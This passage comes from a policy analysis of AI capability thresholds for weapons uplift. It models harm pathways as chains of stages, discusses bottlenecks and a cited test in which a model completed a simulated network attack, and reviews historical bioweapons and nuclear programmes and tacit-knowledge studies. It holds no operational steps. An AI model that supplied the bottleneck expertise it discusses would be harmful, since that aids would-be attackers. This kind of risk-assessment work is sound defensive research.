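Help with B also becomes more valuable well before the shift. Perfecting B adds only 0.36 percentage points at first, but 9 points once C has reached 0.5. Suppose one company releases a model that perfects B, and another releases a model that raises C to 0.5. Separately, the models would add 0.36 and 34.56 points. Together they add 43.56 points, which is 8.64 more than the sum of their separate effects, and bring success to 45%. The first company may have been right to consider its model harmless at release, but the second release made that judgement out of date.

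Under the minimum rule, the shift is more abrupt. If A, B and C were capacities of 90, 80 and 2 units, raising C would increase output one for one until C reached 80, and raising C further would not increase output.

### A formula that contains both rules

Economists often use a more general formula, with a constant elasticity of substitution, that includes the minimum and the product as special cases:

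output = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + … + aₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weights a add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. As σ approaches 0, nothing can make up for a shortage, and the formula becomes the minimum rule. As σ approaches 1, it becomes a product in which each input is raised to the power of its weight. With equal weights, this is the nth root of the plain product, so every input still has the same proportional effect. As σ grows without limit, the inputs add up.

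The next table uses three equally weighted inputs of 90, 80 and 2 units, and shows how much output multiplies when one of them doubles.

| Elasticity σ | Doubling the scarcest input (2 to 4) | Doubling a plentiful input (80 to 160) |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (minimum rule) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 1.01 |
| 1 (product rule) | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Very large (addition) | 1.01 | 1.47 |

A bottleneck threshold doesn't need the minimum rule to hold exactly, because the scarcest input still determines nearly all of the outcome at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. When the elasticity is high, the actor can make up for the scarcest input by using more of the others, so it is the least important input to watch.

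No one has measured the elasticity for a harm pathway, and even in economics the result can depend on which value is chosen. *Comment on Barnett 2025* discusses an estimate of how much output would rise if the remote workforce grew 1,000-fold. The increase is 300-fold with an elasticity of 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold with an elasticity of 0.5. The comment argues against extrapolating from historical data, which cover much smaller changes, because a high elasticity can fall quickly under a large shock and create bottlenecks. The same caution applies to expertise, since a team that copes well with slightly less of it may not cope with none.

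### Weak links in models of AI and growth

Recent work on AI and economic growth uses the same formula with an elasticity below one. Economists call the tasks in such models weak links, because the scarcest task holds back total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026) show in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that output would still be finite even if every task but one were available in infinite quantity. In the simplest version of their model, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

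In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If AI instead makes the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. This happens only once machines take over the last weak links, the tasks that still limit output. Until then, machines can do more of the work than output suggests.

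A harm pathway with low substitution would behave similarly. Models could master most of the stages with little change in the chance of catastrophe, which could then rise steeply once they mastered the last difficult stage. Developers who watched only the overall result would get little warning. This is a good reason to track bottlenecks even if a developer does not make them the threshold.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough. It contrasts this model with the work on weak links, where the tasks that resist automation limit growth.

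Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, question a different assumption, that help with one task leaves the others unchanged. Workers in their model have a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, they spend the saved time on the remaining tasks and do those better. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the machine's effects depend on where the bottlenecks are and how workers rearrange their time around them, so the average share of work it can do is a poor guide to those effects.

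Suppose a team has 50 weeks. Stages A and B are certain to succeed but take 40 weeks, which leaves time for one ten-week attempt at C, with a 20% chance of success. If a model halves the time that A and B take, the team has 30 weeks left for C and can try it three times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The model has more than doubled the team's chance of success without helping with C. CB-2 would not count this kind of help, because the model has not replaced anyone. The gain would be much smaller if the team failed at C because nobody knew how to do it, since three attempts by people who lack the same knowledge are not independent.

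Gains may also come in jumps. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the benefit of automating one step depends on whether AI can also handle the steps next to it. The largest gains come once AI is good enough to make longer chains of steps worthwhile. A developer who tests stages separately could see steady progress in every test and miss the point when a model can carry work from one stage to the next.

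The weak links discussed so far protect the public by holding an attacker back. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that society depends on chains too. An attacker who damages one link, for example by hacking the financial system, can cause harm out of proportion to its size. Weak links may therefore slow the benefits of AI and speed up its risks. For a threshold, this means that a low chance of success on a long pathway does not rule out serious harm if a shorter one leads to a critical link.

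### Alternative routes

An actor may have more than one way to pass a stage. If two independent routes have chances p and q, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the team with chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.02 also has a second route through C with a 0.7 chance, its chance of passing C rises to 1 − 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.706, and its overall chance of success is about 51%. The first route still depends on a very scarce input, but that input is no longer a bottleneck. A model that raised the first route's chance from 0.02 to 0.5 would increase overall success only to about 61%, a 1.2-fold rise compared with 25-fold when there was no second route. A threshold based on the scarce input would require heavy safeguards on this model for a modest gain.

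The opposite mistake, missing a model that raises the risk, is more dangerous. If the second route did not exist until a model opened it, the overall chance of success would rise from 1.44% to about 51%, even though the scarce input was just as scarce. Whether a bottleneck threshold covered this model would depend on the threshold's wording. Anthropic's phrase "functionally substitute" could arguably cover a route that makes the specialist unnecessary, but a test of whether the model has the specialist's knowledge might not detect that route.

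Jones and Tonetti's growth model has a similar structure. Tasks cannot replace each other, but machines and workers are perfect substitutes within each task. In a harm pathway, an input would then be indispensable only if the actor needs the stage *and* has no other way through it. Experts who map bottlenecks have to establish both, and showing that no alternative exists is much harder than showing that a known route is difficult.

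### When success at one stage predicts success at the next

The product rule is exact if the probability for each stage assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. Analysts sometimes multiply probabilities estimated separately for each stage instead, which can badly understate the overall chance of success.

Suppose half of all teams are skilled and have a 0.9 chance of passing each of four stages, while the other half are unskilled and have a 0.1 chance. An analyst who looks at one stage at a time sees an average success rate of 0.5, and multiplying four of these gives a 6.25% chance of passing all four stages. The true chance is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.1⁴, or about 33%. It is higher because teams that pass the first stage are mostly skilled, so they will probably pass the others too. Averaging the two groups hides that skilled teams account for almost all of the danger.

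For alternative routes, assuming independence instead overestimates the chance of success. If the same teams had two routes through a single stage, the formula for independent routes would give 75%, but the true figure is 59%, because a team that fails on one route is probably unskilled and will often fail on the other. Positive correlation therefore makes a long chain less protective, and a second route less useful, than they would be if the outcomes were independent.

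A cybersecurity example shows how large the discrepancy can be. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives two estimates of the chance of completing one type of attack. Multiplying estimates for the separate phases gave 8.4%. In tests on a simulated corporate network, Claude Mythos Preview completed the full attack in six of ten runs (60%). Ten runs is a small sample, but even the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, about 26%, is three times the multiplied estimate.

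The calculation leaves out correlation, which may explain part of this gap. The estimates for the separate phases also came from a different attack scenario, and Anterola and colleagues treat the discrepancy as an open question. The gap is still a reason to be cautious about relying on a product of estimates when nobody has observed the whole chain.

### Chain models as a basis for common thresholds

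Anterola and colleagues published their paper in July 2026 to propose minimum thresholds that outsiders could compare and check across companies. For misuse they start from expected harm:

expected harm = (attempts per year) × (chance of success) × (harm per success)

They then model the chance of success as a chain, with alternative routes at some stages.

In biology this gives them an argument for reassurance. AI models have so far helped most at stages where the main barrier is information, while physical barriers and the need for tacit knowledge limit the chance of completing the whole pathway. Large gains at the easier stages may therefore change the real risk very little. This could help explain a problem Anthropic had with its old wording for novel weapons. In an April 2026 system card quoted by Anterola and colleagues, the company accepted that on a literal reading "many models already"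 gave significant help, but it did not think this reading matched the risks its policy was about.

Anterola and colleagues do not expect this reassurance to last. A simple chain understates the risk because it leaves out alternative routes, and specialised design tools and laboratory automation are turning some physical and practical barriers into information problems, which AI can address more easily. They call the argument "a monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact". None of the studies they cite demonstrates a complete pathway. Their evidence is a good reason to reassess bottlenecks regularly, but they do not estimate how fast the barriers are weakening, so developers cannot infer from it how long the reassurance will hold.

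The paper proposes a working threshold for cyberattacks, which a model would cross by completing all 32 steps of a simulated network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero under fixed test conditions. The earlier models in the comparison never completed the attack, while GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six. This threshold is based on a threat simulation rather than a bottleneck assessment.

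Anterola and colleagues find the evidence in biology too limited to support a numerical threshold. No existing test covers the whole pathway, is trusted by several independent groups, and is still hard enough to distinguish the best models. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that analysts cannot check their estimates against real outcomes. In cybersecurity, analysts can at least use records of past incidents to identify bad estimates.

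One possible biological threshold would use experts' estimates of how much a model helps at each stage. Simulations would combine these estimates, and a model would cross the threshold if it met two conditions. Its uplift at the 90th percentile of the simulated results would have to exceed a figure fixed in advance, such as a doubling of the chance of success, and the gains would have to be concentrated at the stages that experts consider bottlenecks. If the figure were a doubling, a one-in-ten chance that the model doubles the chance of success would be enough to meet the first condition.

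The second condition is meant to exclude models that help only where help no longer matters. Under the product rule, though, such models already fail the first condition because they do not double the overall chance of success. The second condition therefore changes the result only for models that do double the estimated chance. For example, a model that improved an unlisted stage from 0.3 to 0.6 would double the chance of success but not cross the threshold. Requiring gains at the listed stages may be a sensible precaution against unreliable estimates, but experts produce both the estimates, as in GovAI's own risk model, and the list of bottlenecks.

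## Historical cases: what held weapons programmes back

Experts identify the bottlenecks on a harm pathway partly from the record of past weapons programmes. For biological weapons, that record is short: two large state programmes, several smaller ones and a few attempts by groups or individuals. Scholars who have interviewed the participants mostly conclude that these programmes did not fail for lack of materials or written information. They disagree about what was scarce instead, which anyone setting a threshold based on bottlenecks has to specify.

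### The case against materials and information

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that a programme can gather the information and expertise it needs and still fail, because success also depends on how it organises and manages its work. Her 2014 book of the same name expands the article and compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Her evidence includes archives, two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan, and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists.

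In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons is tacit. It belongs to particular people and teams, so a programme has to keep them together, let them talk to each other, and give them years of stable work. The book rejects three common assumptions: that biological weapons are cheap and easy to make because their materials are not scarce, that publications contain all the knowledge needed to repeat the work, and that new equipment makes skill unnecessary.

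Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, discuss the book in an introduction, four reviews and a reply by its author. One reviewer, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, wanted a table comparing the cases. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the causes interact in ways a table would oversimplify. With that warning, a rough version would look like this:

| Programme | Expertise at the start | Main problems inside the programme | Working weapon? |
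|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Long research tradition, damaged under Stalin | Secrecy, fragmentation, political interference | Yes |
| United States | No weapons experience, but access to leading universities | Poor coordination, reorganisations, low priority | Yes |
| Iraq | Reasonable, then lost | Appointments based on loyalty, fear, secrecy | No |
| South Africa | Insufficient | Corruption, unqualified managers | No |
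| Aum Shinrikyo | Some, in neighbouring fields | Secrecy, interruptions, poor judgement | No |

The last column uses Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's definition of a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties, not just local contamination.

### Sixty years of Soviet effort

The Soviet programme had abundant money, facilities and information. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, summarises the history he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas. The programme began in 1928. Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons. The enlarged programme had 40 to 50 facilities, some nominally civilian, and continued until at least 1992. Its scientists had information from the wartime Japanese and American programmes.

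By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and could have begun mass production within a year of an order. The expansion was meant to exploit genetic engineering, but the stockpile still consisted of traditional strains. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds in the roundtable that by the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one, despite what she estimates was a twenty-year head start. Two decades of extra money and staff then brought much smaller gains than their cost would suggest. The minimum rule predicts this pattern when the scarce input is something money can't buy.

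Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes the scarce input was the ability to share and use knowledge. *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, a review of her book by Nolan (2016), describes researchers who had little contact with other scientists, even inside their own laboratories. KGB officers reported on their progress. Some scientists falsified results to protect themselves or their programme, and others followed orders they knew would lead to failure. Success rates improved when the government let scientists on selected projects communicate more openly.

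That improvement is better evidence than the general picture of dysfunction because it shows what happened when one constraint eased in the same system. But the government relaxed the rules where it particularly wanted progress, so those projects may also have received more money and attention, which could explain part of the improvement.

Expertise also took a long time to build. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet facility that recruited leading scientists from a nearby university in the 1970s. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists to train them. American veterans told her that their programme, which began without such teachers, took about two decades to reach the same point. Both figures are participants' recollections, but they suggest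 that even first-rate civilian scientists cannot readily replace weapons specialists.

Carus (2014), reviewing Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, puts more weight on the science itself. Living organisms are less predictable than the materials in a nuclear weapon, and at the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union lacked the skill to work with them as its planners wished. On this account, Soviet expertise was scarce, at least before the expansion, because Stalin's politicisation of biology had devastated the field. Some biologists encouraged the military's interest partly to win funds to rebuild their field.

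The two explanations overlap, because bad organisation can cause a shortage of expertise where someone needs it. A scientist who is not allowed to consult a colleague in another building lacks that colleague's knowledge, however many experts the country employs. This overlap makes the Soviet case hard to apply to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. Isolated Soviet teams might have found a model that replaces one specialist very useful, even though the state had hundreds of specialists.

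The bottleneck in the American programme seems to have shifted from communication among scientists to support and direction from above. According to Nolan, excessive secrecy caused problems in its early years much like those in the Soviet Union. Later its scientists mixed freely with each other and with academics, but the programme still never produced a weapon that satisfied the military. By then, as Eden and colleagues describe, it suffered from poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority.

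### Iraq and the price of loyalty

Much of what outsiders know about Iraq's biological weapons programme comes from the United Nations inspections that followed the 1991 Gulf War. The programme had a state's resources and, at the beginning, some competent scientists, but the regime then replaced many of them with people it trusted politically. In her Hear This Idea interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that the remaining specialists had trained in fields that did not match their work. She traces this to secrecy. The leaders of a covert programme fear defectors and informers, so they choose loyal staff, who are not always competent.

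Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book groups the Iraqi and Soviet programmes together as badly managed in similar ways. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who studies nuclear programmes, objects in the roundtable that this doesn't explain how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its management was the opposite of what good science needs. He suggests that the programme's size and fragmentation, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts as weaknesses, gave Soviet scientists some protection from Moscow, while Iraq's smaller team had no such protection from Saddam Hussein. On this view, the two programmes differed in how much autonomy their scientists had.

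Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that Soviet scientists had little autonomy, because the KGB and the Communist Party had representatives in every facility. She credits the programme's successes to a few directors and politicians who worked around the system. She cites South Africa as a counterexample to the idea that scientists do well when politicians leave them alone. The director of its programme had complete freedom from political and military control and used it to enrich himself.

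The South African example shows that autonomy is not enough, but Hymans could still be right that it helps. Her explanation of the Soviet successes, that some directors found some freedom to act, is fairly close to his. But neither can measure autonomy in the two countries and compare it with results.

The Iraqi case matters for setting a threshold because the shortage of expertise was partly a result of secrecy. Every specialist a covert programme recruits is another person who might talk. A model that replaced a specialist would reduce the number of people the programme had to trust, so it might ease an organisational constraint as well as a technical one. But under a regime that punishes bad news, the model's users would have the same reasons as their predecessors to report false progress.

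### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the main case for judging what a well-funded private group can do. It began as a yoga school in Tokyo in the 1980s, became a doomsday cult, and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. The most detailed study of its weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), first published in 2011 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The study draws on interviews with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row.

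Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research into the cult, summarises the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Aum Shinrikyo spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly attempted biological attacks. As far as anyone knows, these harmed nobody, and the authorities did not recognise them at the time.

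The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Several of its attempts to assassinate individuals with chemicals failed, but it murdered a man in Osaka with the nerve agent VX in December 1994. It also killed and injured people with sarin, another nerve agent, on several occasions, most notoriously on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

This contrast is useful because the same leaders, with the same money and the same need for secrecy, got different results from chemical and biological work. Danzig argues in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that biological work requires "a hands-on feel", whereas suitably trained people can do the chemical work from written instructions. This supports the view that tacit knowledge was the bottleneck in the cult's biological programme. But the cult may simply have had better chemists than biologists, in which case we can learn less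 from the contrast about the two kinds of weapon.

Scholars also disagree about how much expertise the cult had. Bleek credits it with some relevant expertise, though its chief biologist lacked hands-on experience with the organisms involved. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, describing much the same people, says in her interview that nobody involved had expertise that really applied. If those people count as trained, Aum would be evidence about expert uplift, because it shows that training in a neighbouring field is not enough. If they count as beginners, the case is about novices and offers little evidence about the well-resourced team of recent PhDs in Anthropic's CB-2.

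The cult had problems besides lack of skill. Late in 1990, police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Expecting a raid, the cult dismantled its weapons facilities and did not resume biological work in earnest until 1992. Bleek attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the task, and considers it overdetermined, because solving the problem that most probably stopped the cult would have left several others in its way.

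Aum therefore had poor chances at most stages, the situation a bottleneck threshold handles worst under the product rule. A later group with the same resources but better judgement might have fewer weak stages.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

A few years later, an attacker who apparently already had the expertise killed people without the help of an organisation. In the autumn of 2001, the attacker posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news outlets and two senators. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) reports that 22 people fell ill and five of them died.

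The FBI's anthrax inquiry took more than 600,000 hours of investigators' time over seven years, according to KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011). The bureau concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, carried out the attacks alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors brought charges, so the case never went to trial.

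In the same year the FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review its scientific methods. The committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from (Virtual Biosecurity Center, 2011). This makes the attacker's identity, and so the attacker's level of skill, less certain than the official account implies. It does not clear Ivins, because the FBI also relied on other evidence.

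If the FBI was right about Ivins, the case fits the view that expertise is scarce and that those who have it face far lower barriers. It also weakens the claim that a biological attack always needs a well-run organisation. But Ivins also had a well-equipped laboratory, a legitimate reason to be in it, and colleagues who had no reason to suspect him. An outsider with an AI model as knowledgeable as Ivins would have lacked all of these. Because Ivins had both the expertise and these other advantages, his case alone cannot show which mattered most.

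The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and disrupted the United States, but the attack was far smaller than the catastrophes that capability thresholds address. The letters probably would not meet Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's definition of a working weapon. They are therefore weak evidence about whether one expert could cause mass casualties.

### Nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons look like the easiest case for bottleneck analysis. No state can build one without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the technology for making these fissile materials is expensive, specialised and hard to hide. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this model misled governments about biological weapons. Analysts used to looking for scarce materials found none and concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make.

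Even for nuclear weapons, though, the material is only part of the explanation. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans notes that at least half of the weapons projects launched since 1970 have definitively failed, and most of the others took far longer than expected, even though nuclear hardware and knowledge have spread around the world. He blames rulers in many developing countries, who interfere in their scientists' technical work and so destroy the professional spirit it depends on.

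Over the same decades, governments created export controls, safeguards and inspections to stop the bomb from spreading, as Hymans himself mentions in an interview (Keck, 2012, *Jacques E. C. Hymans*). These would also slow projects down. Most projects launched since 1970 also belong to poorer states than the first nuclear powers, so poverty as well as management may have contributed to their failures.

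Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) uses archives and interviews with scientists and officials to compare two of the failures, Iraq and Libya. Iraq almost succeeded, while Libya never came close. According to the Wilson Center's summary of the book, she attributes much of the difference to state capacity. Both were dictatorships, but Iraq had more of the institutions and skilled people that a large technical project needs. Eden and colleagues note that frightened scientists also gave both leaders unrealistic timetables.

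According to a review in The New York Review of Books, both Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi had mixed feelings about nuclear weapons and always put the survival of their regimes' ideologies first. If so, the Iraqi and Libyan programmes don't show what a fully committed government could have done.

Libya's case shows that the bottleneck an analyst identifies can depend on the level of description. Libya bought enrichment equipment on the black market, but according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley the equipment stayed in its crates because nobody knew how to use it. Libya lacked fissile material because it lacked engineers, and it lacked engineers because the state had never built the institutions to train and employ them.

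All three descriptions are true, but they lead to different thresholds. A developer who names the material as the bottleneck may conclude that an AI model adds no nuclear risk, since a model cannot supply uranium. One who names engineering skill has to test whether the model provides it. One who names state institutions might conclude that the model adds little. Developers cannot choose the level of description from the historical record alone, because they also need to know which of these shortages a model could affect.

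### How far the record supports a threshold

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's framework has three internal factors and five external ones, such as foreign assistance and political priority. Even if each factor could only be favourable or unfavourable, there would be 256 possible combinations, and her book covers five programmes. That is too few to isolate the effect of any one factor, though the cases can show that a factor is plausible.

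There are even fewer cases among private groups. Bleek knows of only two that tried to make and spread weapons of the kind Aum attempted: Aum itself and whoever sent the 2001 letters. If both count as failures to cause mass casualties, and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, then the chance of two failures is (1 − p)². This stays above 5% until p reaches about 78%, so two failures alone rule out very little. Nobody thinks p is as high as 78%, but that judgement rests on what experts know about the difficulties.

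Hymans argues that the biological and nuclear studies strengthen each other because they reach similar conclusions. This is true to some extent, but the studies are not independent. Both include Iraq under the same ruler, and the scholars draw on each other's work.

Secrecy makes the sample small and possibly unrepresentative. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that the West learned the full size of the Soviet programme only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Carus points out that historians know some Soviet projects only by their code names, and that one of the largest gaps in the record concerns the weapons themselves. He finds it hard to believe that such a huge programme had so little military capability. If he is right, the Soviet Union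 achieved more than the record shows, and the barriers were lower than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley suggests.

Historians also have to decide what counts as failure. Hymans complains in the roundtable that the book has no clear measure of success comparable to the first test explosion in nuclear studies. An army wants weapons that are accurate, predictable and safe for its own troops, so a programme can fall short of military requirements and still be a serious danger to civilians. Hymans cites a 1979 accident at a Soviet facility that killed dozens of people and could have killed many more. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that an accident is not a weapon and that her definition, which she had put in a footnote, is about mass casualties. This settles how she classifies the five programmes, but accounts of military frustration may still overstate the difficulty for someone with less demanding aims.

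South Africa raises a similar problem. Hymans notes that the people in charge of its programme mainly wanted it to supply death squads with means of assassination, which it did. They might have organised the programme differently if they had wanted a weapon of mass destruction, so what looks like a constraint may just reflect the programme's goal.

A failed programme also provides little evidence about the stages it never reached. Montgomery similarly argues that the Soviet programme had so many other problems that its disappointing results in genetic engineering are a poor test of whether a more competent team could have made the technology work. An analyst who treats those results as proof of a technical barrier could seriously underestimate such a team.

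The findings also do not transfer easily from states to small groups. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concedes that Aum, with its wealth and stable base, operated more like a state than most terrorist groups do. A group that is fighting a war or on the run faces obstacles that her cases do not cover. Another reviewer, Philip Egert, observes that such groups often prefer cheap and proven methods to years of uncertain research. Biological attacks may therefore be rare because groups lack interest as well as ability, and a tool that made the work look more promising could increase their interest before it increased their ability.

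Technology has also advanced since these programmes ended. Lynn Eden, who introduces the roundtable, asks whether claims about tacit knowledge will still hold for gene editing, which arrived when the book was almost finished. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers in her interview that people made the same predictions about gene editing as they now make about AI, and that ten years later scientists were still learning how to use it. New tools solve some problems and create others, which users need expertise to recognise.

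She leaves open the possibility that AI could matter. She wants analysts to ask who the user is, what that user already knows, and how much a tool would help, and she considers even a 10% improvement large. This is close to the reasoning behind a general-uplift threshold, although her work gives perhaps the best historical support for naming a bottleneck.

Her interview predates the strongest current models, and her argument assumes that the tool cannot notice or correct its user's mistakes. If a model can do this, the historical comparison with laboratory equipment is weaker. We cannot estimate from past programmes how much weaker, because none of them had a similar tool.

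### What the cases do refute

Defenders of the historical argument can accept most of these objections, because one of its conclusions does not need a large sample. A single well-documented exception refutes the claim that anyone with the right information, materials and equipment can make a biological weapon, and Iraq is such an exception. The Soviet Union had all three in great quantity and still missed some of its main goals. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan, likewise concludes that success depended on more than money, written instructions and equipment. Aum is a less clear case, because Bleek thinks it probably never obtained the right materials.

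The Iraqi and Soviet programmes had the information and still fell short. This is enough to refute the claim that information suffices, even if we don't know exactly why they fell short. Good answers to factual questions therefore don't by themselves show that a model is dangerous, and a developer who relied only on a test of factual knowledge would probably overestimate the risk.

Anthropic goes further in its premise for CB-2, which is that scarce expertise is the primary barrier to novel weapons. The historical cases support this unevenly. Aum fits reasonably well, and so do the 2001 anthrax letters if the FBI identified the right person. The Soviet programme fits only if a shortage of expertise includes knowledge that secrecy kept from the people who needed it. Iraq had some of the experts it needed but drove them out. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that expertise is necessary but not sufficient,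 which fits CB-2's end-to-end condition better than its sentence about replacing a specialist.

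## Field studies and interviews: tacit knowledge as a barrier

The chemist Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century. He observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Most cyclists, for example, could not explain how they stay upright, and children do not learn to ride from a list of instructions. Polanyi thought that scientific research depends on the same kind of knowledge. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), his reasons were partly political. He feared state control of science, and a government cannot take over knowledge that exists only in the people who do the research.

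Several of the historical weapons programmes seem to have failed because they lacked tacit knowledge. If so, an AI model might not have saved them, because a chatbot can convey only what can be put into words and pictures. To find out how much can be conveyed this way, sociologists have followed scientists as they try to repeat each other's work.

### Copying a laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a powerful new gas laser, which it had first operated two years earlier and kept secret. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied other laboratories' attempts to copy it. He interviewed staff in depth at the seven British laboratories he found that had built the laser or were trying to, and later interviewed scientists at five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. The laser suited this kind of study because it either worked or didn't,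 which showed whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge needed to build it.

None of the people Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was already a large literature. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff transfers. Two respondents described failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. Yet anyone who had built the simplest version once could build another in a few days. Collins concluded that the skill spread through people who already had it.

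In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins gives an example of what the documents left out. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not where they should sit. Scientists working from the diagram naturally put one heavy component on the bench, which made its connecting wire too long for the laser to work. Scientists who had visited a working laboratory had seen the frame that held the component in place and built their own.

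Laboratories could also go wrong by taking too much care. One source laboratory described the shape of the laser's electrodes with a set of equations and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British laboratory tried to meet this standard and could not overcome the difficulties. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The source laboratory could not have warned anyone because it did not know that the precision was unnecessary.

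However, scientists also withheld some knowledge that they could easily have put into words. The British universities saw each other as competitors, and one scientist admitted telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The early articles served mainly to establish who had built the laser first. Collins mentions a later article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but the American laboratory that set out to follow it still telephoned the authors first, and changed its plans after the call. He did not yet know whether the laboratory had succeeded. His study is therefore strong evidence that ordinary scientific papers were not enough, but much weaker evidence that a full written account would also have been inadequate. The call also suggests that words can convey more when the reader can ask questions, as a chatbot's user can.

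Collins is cautious about generalizing from his findings. He chose a new experimental field partly because it would illustrate his point well, and he accepts that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without reading anything. A British and a French laboratory came close to doing this with a more advanced version, which they built no more than six months after the Canadians. His subjects were trained physicists, so they resemble the team of recent PhDs in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold more than the novices in CB-1. Most of them eventually built a working laser.

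### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why people do not put it into words. People could write down relational knowledge but haven't, perhaps because it is secret or because those who have it don't realise others need it. Somatic knowledge is in the body, like a cyclist's balance. Collective knowledge belongs to a group, and people absorb it by taking part in the group's life.

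| Kind | Example | What an AI model could do in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | Where to put a laser's heavy component | State it, if the model has read it or can work it out |
| Somatic | A steady and practised hand | Explain the movement and correct mistakes, but the learner still has to practise |
| Collective | A research team's shared sense of which results to trust | Pass on whatever the group's writing reveals |

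A model that reads only text depends on what its user mentions. Scientists whose laser failed because of a long wire would probably not have mentioned the wire, since they did not know it mattered. A model that can interpret images might notice it in a photograph. Image-reading models can therefore convey more relational knowledge than text-only ones, even if both know the same physics. They can also help with somatic knowledge by watching a learner and giving feedback, which could shorten the practice but would not replace it.

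Collective knowledge is the hardest case. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book, explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society rather than in any one brain, and thinks it lets people respond to social context in ways that machines cannot. Language models have weakened that claim, because they have learned a great deal from text alone about how people use language. But a team that works in secret publishes little for a model to learn from.

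According to Taber, laboratories struggle to pass on craft knowledge without exchanging staff, and Collins also classifies some of this knowledge as collective. The same laboratory skill may therefore be partly relational, partly somatic and partly collective. A model could supply the relational part, but the user might still lack the somatic and collective parts.

### Nuclear weapons designers

Knowledge that exists only in people can be lost when they die. Drawing on the historical record and interviews with American weapons designers, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented" if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation of designers. The physics would still be in textbooks, but a country that wanted the weapons again would have to go through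 something like the original invention.

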